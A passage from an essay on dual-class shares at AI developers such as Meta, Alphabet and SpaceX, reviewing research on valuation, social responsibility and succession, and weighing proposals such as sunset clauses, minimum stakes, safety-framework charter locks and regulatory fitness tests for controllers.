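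| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, equal votes | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

Investors who bought dual-class technology companies did very well, but outside technology the advantage was less than two points. A few huge successes can raise an average like this, and the most promising companies are the ones whose founders can insist on extra votes. Three years is also too short to show what happens as a founder ages.

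### An advantage that fades

Economists who study how companies change as they age usually compare them by Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. In *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) examined American companies from 1980 to 2019. They paired 563 dual-class companies with equal-vote companies that were in the same industry, had listed within two years of them, had broadly similar assets, and were as close as possible in profitability.

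At the end of the year they listed, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20, a premium of 14% over their partners' 2.81. After adjusting for other differences, Cremers and colleagues found that the premium disappeared about seven years after listing and turned into a lasting discount of about 0.2. But in two of their three further checks, the discount appeared only after nine years.

The early valuation premium came mostly from companies with relatively young founders in senior posts. The later decline was sharpest where the gap between insiders' votes and their equity had widened. Few controllers gave up their extra votes voluntarily. About a fifth of the companies moved to equal votes within a decade, and the rate fell as companies aged. Cremers and colleagues caution that highly valued companies may simply be more likely to choose dual-class shares, and then lose their high valuations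 as most companies do.

In *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026) dealt with part of this problem by following companies that changed their voting structure after listing. Between 1971 and 2022, about 230 companies adopted unequal votes and about 350 abandoned them. Adopting them raised q by 0.21 compared with companies that kept equal votes. The gain lasted about five years and had essentially gone after ten. The companies also produced more patents, and that increase persisted.

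Their explanation is that a founder whom shareholders cannot dismiss works harder at first, because nobody can take away the rewards later. But over time the founder also diverts more of the company's profits to private ends. Suppose the extra effort multiplies profits by *m*, and the fraction diverted rises from zero towards a ceiling *d* at speed *s*. If *r* is investors' required return minus the company's growth rate, their model implies that after *t* years the share price, relative to that of an equal-vote company, is

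**m × [1 − d + d × r/(r + s) × e^(−st)]**

For example, suppose extra effort raises profits by 20%, the diverted fraction approaches 20%, *s* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.05. The dual-class company starts with a 4% premium, loses it after about seven years and ends with a 4% discount. If the extra effort raised profits by 25% instead, the company would never trade at a discount. So even for investors, the right time to end a founder's control varies from founder to founder.

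Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and his staff compared dual-class companies with and without sunset clauses, which provide for unequal voting rights to end. They studied 157 listings over 15 years, 71 with sunsets and 86 without. The companies without sunsets traded at a significant discount seven or more years after listing, according to IAS Plus' *SEC commissioner calls for curb on dual-class ‘forever’ shares* (2018). Jackson called the analysis preliminary. Founder-controlled companies are also less likely to accept sunsets, so the two groups may have had different kinds of controllers from the start.

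Adams and Ferreira still consider the link between unequal voting rights and company value unproven, partly because the results change with the sample. A study of listings from 1990 to 1998, when fewer dual-class companies were technology companies led by their founders, found that dual-class companies sold at a discount from the first day.

### Could extra votes make a founder easier to replace?

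Some economists argue that separating votes from equity can make it easier for a better manager to take control. Adams and Ferreira give most weight to a model by Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2015), in which the price of the founder's shares is the obstacle to a change of control.

Suppose a founder owns half of a company whose shares carry equal votes. She knows whether the company is worth 60 or 100 under her management, but outsiders think each is equally likely. A rival who owns a few shares could add 10 to its value either way. To take control, he has to buy her half, which is worth 30 or 50 to her. She will say her half is worth 50 in both cases. If he pays 50, he gets shares worth 35 or 55 under his management, or 45 on average, so he expects to overpay. If he offers 32, she sells only when the company is worth 60. The better manager therefore never takes over the more valuable company.

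If she can give the rival her votes and keep her shares, they no longer have to agree on what the shares are worth. She gains 5 from his improvements, so she has a reason to let him run the company.

This works only if the founder cares more about money than about being in charge. A higher share price would not address Musk's concern about losing control of a robot army. The model also requires votes that can be transferred to an outsider, but supervoting shares at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX generally lose their extra votes when an outsider buys them. A founder at these companies can appoint a better chief executive but cannot give that person the lasting control the model requires.

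The evidence is mixed on whether dual-class shares make a company less likely to be acquired. Half of 142 American companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998 had been acquired by 2004, the same rate as similar companies with equal votes. But Aran and colleagues found a lower acquisition rate among newer technology companies, which suggests that dual-class shares do make acquisition less likely.

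### What share prices leave out

None of these results measures safety. If a developer profits from a release that harms everyone else, its q rises unless investors expect it to pay for the harm. If a founder holds the release back, q falls. In Kim and colleagues' model, a founder who gives up profits for the public's sake looks the same as one who spends them on a private hobby. The discount that appears after seven or more years could therefore come from founders becoming more selfish, more careless or, in principle, more responsible.

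Research on companies' social and environmental conduct is more relevant to the question. Forst, Chavez and colleagues (2021), in *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility*, found that dual-class companies had worse records when the gap between insiders' control and their equity was larger, mainly in how the companies treated employees and local communities. This finding is consistent with the incentive argument against controllers with small stakes.

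Age also seems to affect social responsibility, but in the opposite direction from share prices. *CSR performance of dual-class firms in different life cycle stages* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied American companies from 1991 to 2018. Young dual-class companies did less for social responsibility than equal-vote companies of the same age, while mature ones did more. Perhaps founders care more about their reputation once they have made a fortune. If the same were true of AI, SpaceX would be a bigger worry than Meta or Alphabet. But maturity doesn't guarantee responsible decisions, since Meta's dispute over parental controls for its chatbots came 12 years after its listing.

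Gillan, Sekerci and Starks (2023) found that managers responded more strongly to the environmental demands investors showed through share-price movements when the largest shareholders had more power. The effect was particularly clear at family and dual-class companies. Powerful owners may therefore make companies more responsive to whatever the market rewards. That helps safety if investors reward caution, but a founder who reacts this way would also speed up when the market rewards faster releases.

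Company promises may be a poor guide to what companies do. *Are family firms greener* (2026) concludes that family companies "promise less but deliver more" on the environment, partly because they dislike voluntary disclosure. An outsider who judged AI developers by their published safety frameworks could likewise underrate a careful company that publishes little. Overrating a careless company because of its published commitments is more dangerous, and xAI's missed deadlines show that a company may not keep the commitments it publishes.

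All these studies concern harms common enough to measure, such as pollution and poor treatment of staff. A catastrophic AI release might happen once or never, so a company's record of ordinary good conduct may not show how its founder would handle one. Only a handful of frontier developers have controlling founders, too few for a similar statistical comparison.

### When a founder dies, sells or leaves

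Companies differ most in what happens when a founder dies.

| Event | Meta | Alphabet | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder dies | Control can pass to a successor he has chosen | His ten-vote shares become ordinary shares, after a delay of up to nine months if the other founder votes them | Family members and trusts can keep the ten votes a share |
| Founder sells to an outsider | The shares lose their extra votes | The shares lose their extra votes | The shares lose their extra votes |
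| Founder leaves management | He keeps his votes | He keeps his votes | He keeps his votes |

Before it went public in 2012, Facebook warned investors that if Zuckerberg still controlled the company when he died, control might pass to someone he had chosen. Its 2016 plan for a new share structure would have ended his extra votes if he stopped leading the company, with some exceptions. Facebook dropped the plan, including this useful limit on his control, after shareholders sued.

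Founder control has the clearest end point at Alphabet. Page and Brin together had 52.7% of the votes at the 2026 meeting. If they hold equal numbers of ten-vote shares and one of them dies, his shares would convert to one-vote shares. The survivor would then have about 35% of the votes, and other shareholders could outvote him.

At SpaceX, the extra votes have no end date. The Council of Institutional Investors complained that they would "persist indefinitely, converting only upon transfer", and the charter exempts many transfers within a family. Musk's heirs could therefore keep the ten-vote shares, which carry the right to choose 51% of the directors. Altman says Musk once suggested a similar arrangement for OpenAI. An heir might be more careful than Musk, but neither the public nor SpaceX's other investors would have any say in who inherited control.

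A founder who is alive but no longer competent may be the hardest case. At SpaceX, nobody can remove Musk from his posts without his votes. If he could no longer make decisions, the outcome would probably depend on whoever had legal authority to vote for him, perhaps under a private document that other shareholders had never seen. Sonnenfeld and Tian, who generally defend dual-class shares, cite the last years of Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media company Viacom. From 2015, people close to Redstone fought in court over whether he was still mentally competent, while his votes still determined who ran the business. A similar fight at a frontier developer could leave its staff unsure whose orders to follow when someone had to stop a dangerous model.

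Founders sometimes leave before the rules require it. Aran and Pollman argue in *Ousted* that poor results, legal trouble, and pressure from employees and the public can push out founders who still have strong voting power. Adam Neumann, the co-founder of the office company WeWork, resigned as chief executive in 2019 despite his supervoting shares, after investors refused to support its planned listing. But WeWork was running out of money. Zuckerberg kept his job when Meta's shares lost 64% of their value in 2022 because the company remained very profitable. This pressure is weakest on founders who can pay for AI development out of their own companies' revenue.

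### Proposals to limit founders' votes

Large investors most often ask for a sunset clause with a fixed date, like the seven-year limit they wanted at SpaceX. The Council of Institutional Investors says a growing fraction of dual-class companies accept such a limit. It has also asked the American stock exchanges to require one, according to *The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures* (2019), which opposes the idea. A seven-year limit would have ended the founders' extra votes at Google in 2011, three years before it bought DeepMind, and at Facebook in 2019. Musk's extra votes at SpaceX would last until June 2033.

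The main objection is that any date is arbitrary. Sonnenfeld and Tian report that more than half of the ten best-performing dual-class companies of the past two decades had controllers who stayed over 20 years, and that all of those controllers did better after their first ten years than during them. Choosing the ten best performers almost guarantees an encouraging answer, but the formula above also gives different dates for different founders, so the objection doesn't depend on their list.

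Kim and colleagues suggest that founders who expect to lose control under a sunset clause may make less effort from the start, which is a less familiar problem. When companies without sunset clauses moved to equal votes, their value initially fell, but at companies with sunset clauses it barely changed. Kim and colleagues suspect that the founders' weaker effort had left less value to lose. Another possibility is that investors had already allowed for the change.

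A fixed date could also damage safety commitments. Investors who disliked a founder's caution would only have to wait, and a founder who feared the next controller might rush to build powerful AI before the deadline. Yet seven years may be far too long, given how quickly AI advances. In 2019 the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-2, which could barely keep a story coherent for a page.

Extra votes could instead end on an event such as the founder's death, incapacity or departure from management. This would prevent heirs and absent founders from keeping control, without taking it from a founder who is still doing the job well. But a founder who would lose control by retiring has a strong reason never to retire. Page and Brin might not have handed Alphabet to Pichai in 2019 if they would have lost their voting majority by doing so. Founders can also avoid many triggers. Adams and Ferreira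 describe an earlier version of Kim and colleagues' research, which found that two-thirds of dual-class companies had some kind of sunset, but that most of these depended on share sales or ownership levels that the controller could manage.

Requiring founders to hold a minimum equity stake to keep their extra votes would make them bear more of the losses they cause. Bebchuk and Kastiel call a controller with less than 15% of the equity a small-minority controller. If the minimum were set at 15%, Zuckerberg would lose his extra votes and Musk would keep his. Sonnenfeld and Tian object that such rules punish generosity, since a founder could lose control of the company by giving shares to charity.

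A bigger problem for safety is that a larger stake also makes caution more expensive for the founder. In the earlier takeover example, a founder with 12% of the company would refuse the reckless buyer if preventing a dollar of harm was worth at least 1.2 cents to him. With a 2% stake, 0.2 cents would be enough. A minimum stake therefore discourages founders from wasting money on dangerous projects, but it also discourages them from giving up money to avoid harm.

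A more targeted limit would leave the founder in control of everything except safety promises. The charter could bar the company from weakening its published safety framework unless a majority of the other shareholders agree, with one vote per share. Such a rule would have required a vote at Meta before the company replaced its promise to stop developing a critical model. The rule would work only if those shareholders wanted to keep the promise. No AI proposal at Meta or Alphabet in 2025 or 2026 won more than about a third of the votes not held by the founders, and the other shareholders might approve almost any change they expected to speed up growth.

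Someone would also have to decide what counts as weakening. Meta's new framework dropped the explicit promise to stop but added rules on loss of control, and its lawyers could fairly have called it stronger overall. Founders who knew that a promise would be hard to withdraw might make vaguer ones. Giving the vote to independent guardians would avoid relying on shareholders, but someone would still have to define weakening.

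The last proposal is for governments to require approval for anyone who controls a frontier developer, as in banking. Since 1978, anyone who wants to buy control of an American bank has had to notify a federal regulator, which can refuse on the grounds of competence, experience or integrity. Unlike the other limits, this one would let a regulator consider public safety before a person gained control, and it would cover heirs as well as buyers.

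A fitness test for controllers would also let a government decide who may control the most capable AI. During the Pentagon dispute, an administration with the power to declare a controller unfit could have threatened Anthropic's founders directly. Testing only new controllers would reduce this danger, since officials could not use the test against a founder already in place. But it would exempt Musk and Zuckerberg for life, and officials could still reject heirs until they found one who would do as they asked.
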